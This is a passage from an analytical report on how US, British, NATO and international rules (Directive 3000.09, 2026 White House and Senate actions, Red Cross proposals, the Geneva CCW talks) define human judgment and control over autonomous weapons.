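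Some flexibility is reasonable, as the comparison between the sea and the town shows. But the phrase doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate, how recent the judgment must be, or whether it must concern a particular target. A government could call very slight involvement appropriate, and a critic could not prove it wrong from the wording alone.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that American officials reject the critics' phrase because they think it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided missiles don't meet, let alone unguided weapons. That is a fair objection to the strict version, but Moyes's version would allow many of those missiles. A commander using a drone that hunts warships for half an hour in a mapped area of sea could satisfy both standards by doing the same things.

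### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, complains that even senior defence leaders wrongly say it requires a human in the loop. That phrase doesn't appear in the directive, which also doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. For nuclear weapons, however, the United States promised in a separate 2022 policy to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a presidential decision to use them.

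Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target where communications have failed. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can override it after that. He counts both the authorisation and the launch as human judgment. He considers an autonomous tank a harder case because it would meet varied targets and surroundings, and he expects it to need much more supervision.

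The Department of Defense directive does require limits on time and place. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first edition in 2012, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the earlier text limited only time, not area, but made the stronger demand that testing "ensure" these results. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

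But the directive sets no maximum area or duration. A commander who intended a weapon to search a whole province for a week would comply with its wording if the weapon did so. The law of war might still forbid the attack, but the directive's own limits depend on the commander choosing sensible ones.

Most of the directive concerns permission to build and field weapons. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. It also exempts weapons that strike only what an operator has selected, which would include the lock-on drones used in Ukraine. If a manufacturer updated such a drone's software so that it could search for targets itself, the American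 military would have to put it through the full review. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive excludes mines, and also systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software such as Maven therefore seems to fall outside it, so the directive would not have governed how officers reviewed the list that included the school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a wider definition that would treat a software-driven kill chain, the process from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

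### A checklist for commanders

The shortage of guidance on using these weapons is the subject of Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, which the US Army War College published in January. Brennan Deveraux argues that the Pentagon worries too much about what an operator can do after activating the weapon and too little about what a commander must do before. He proposes rules under four headings:

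- Certification, which means training and qualifying the people who plan for these weapons or use them.
- Authority, which covers what a commander must complete before launch.
- Restrictions on targets and situations, with a checklist that makes staff set limits for each mission.
- Accountability, including investigations and perhaps a database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

This is the most practical of the American proposals, because it would require someone to write down the limits that the directive leaves to a commander's intentions. An investigator could then compare them with what the commander knew at the time.

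Deveraux is less convincing when he argues that humans always control these weapons because they design them, assign their missions, and choose when and where to use them, since people can do all of that badly. He also believes proper planning by a trained staff supplies the judgment needed to launch. That may be true of a search for warships in a mapped area, but trained staff also planned the strike on Minab, using records that were years out of date. The checklist should at least require staff to record how old their information is and how long they expect it to stay valid.

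### Attempts to change the American rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the update as a way to keep pace with AI, with annual reviews to follow. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises the aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Meeting that aim would not by itself require anyone to look at a target.

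It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and a newer edition could change any of the provisions described above. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change, but does not have to notify the public. In a letter that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment.

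*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Liang, it would not require a human to approve each attack, and it urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as possible.

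The wording on intervention could still matter a great deal. If people must be able to intervene throughout an attack, the rule would exclude Horowitz's missile and any drone that searches for targets and stops communicating after launch. If a weapon only needs a means of intervention that works while its communications link does, the rule would change much less. The bill would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could provide some of the missing evidence about mistakes people stopped in time. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

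Some of the pressure for legislation came from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

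Anthropic's terms on weapons were stricter than the directive, which does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. But a company's contract is a weak substitute for a public rule, because the government can look for another supplier. Trump's June memorandum also makes such contract terms harder to enforce. According to the White House, it requires departments to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or modify an AI system that troops depend on.

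### The Red Cross, Britain and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those aimed at people. For other autonomous weapons, the committee wants limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, such as keeping them away from civilians. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons and be able to step in and switch them off.

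The drone hunting warships could satisfy the limits on target, time and area, but in a town it would fail the condition about civilians. The requirement for supervision would be hard to meet even at sea, because a drone that the enemy has jammed can't receive an order to stop. Governments that adopted the Red Cross's rules would have to decide whether a short search in an empty area could make up for being unable to stop the drone.

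Britain's wording falls between the American position and that of the critics. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that a British defence publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while a wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain accepts the phrase that the United States rejects, but qualifies it so heavily that it need not mean a final check. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

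The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Governments there have partly agreed on advance limits. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In 2025 the group's chair circulated a working draft that also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording combined the American term, "judgement", with the critics' term, "control", and left each government to decide what suited the context.

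The report that the expert group adopted in September 2026 was heavily watered down, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). When governments met in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

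Magnus Løvold describes how the text was cut back on the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

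The outcome gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, but governments put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist reports that the United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", though the mandate does not commit any state to a treaty.

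The US government opposes a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. In another 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons in some places, but it is an argument only against an outright ban. A treaty could limit where and for how long these weapons search without giving up the accuracy.
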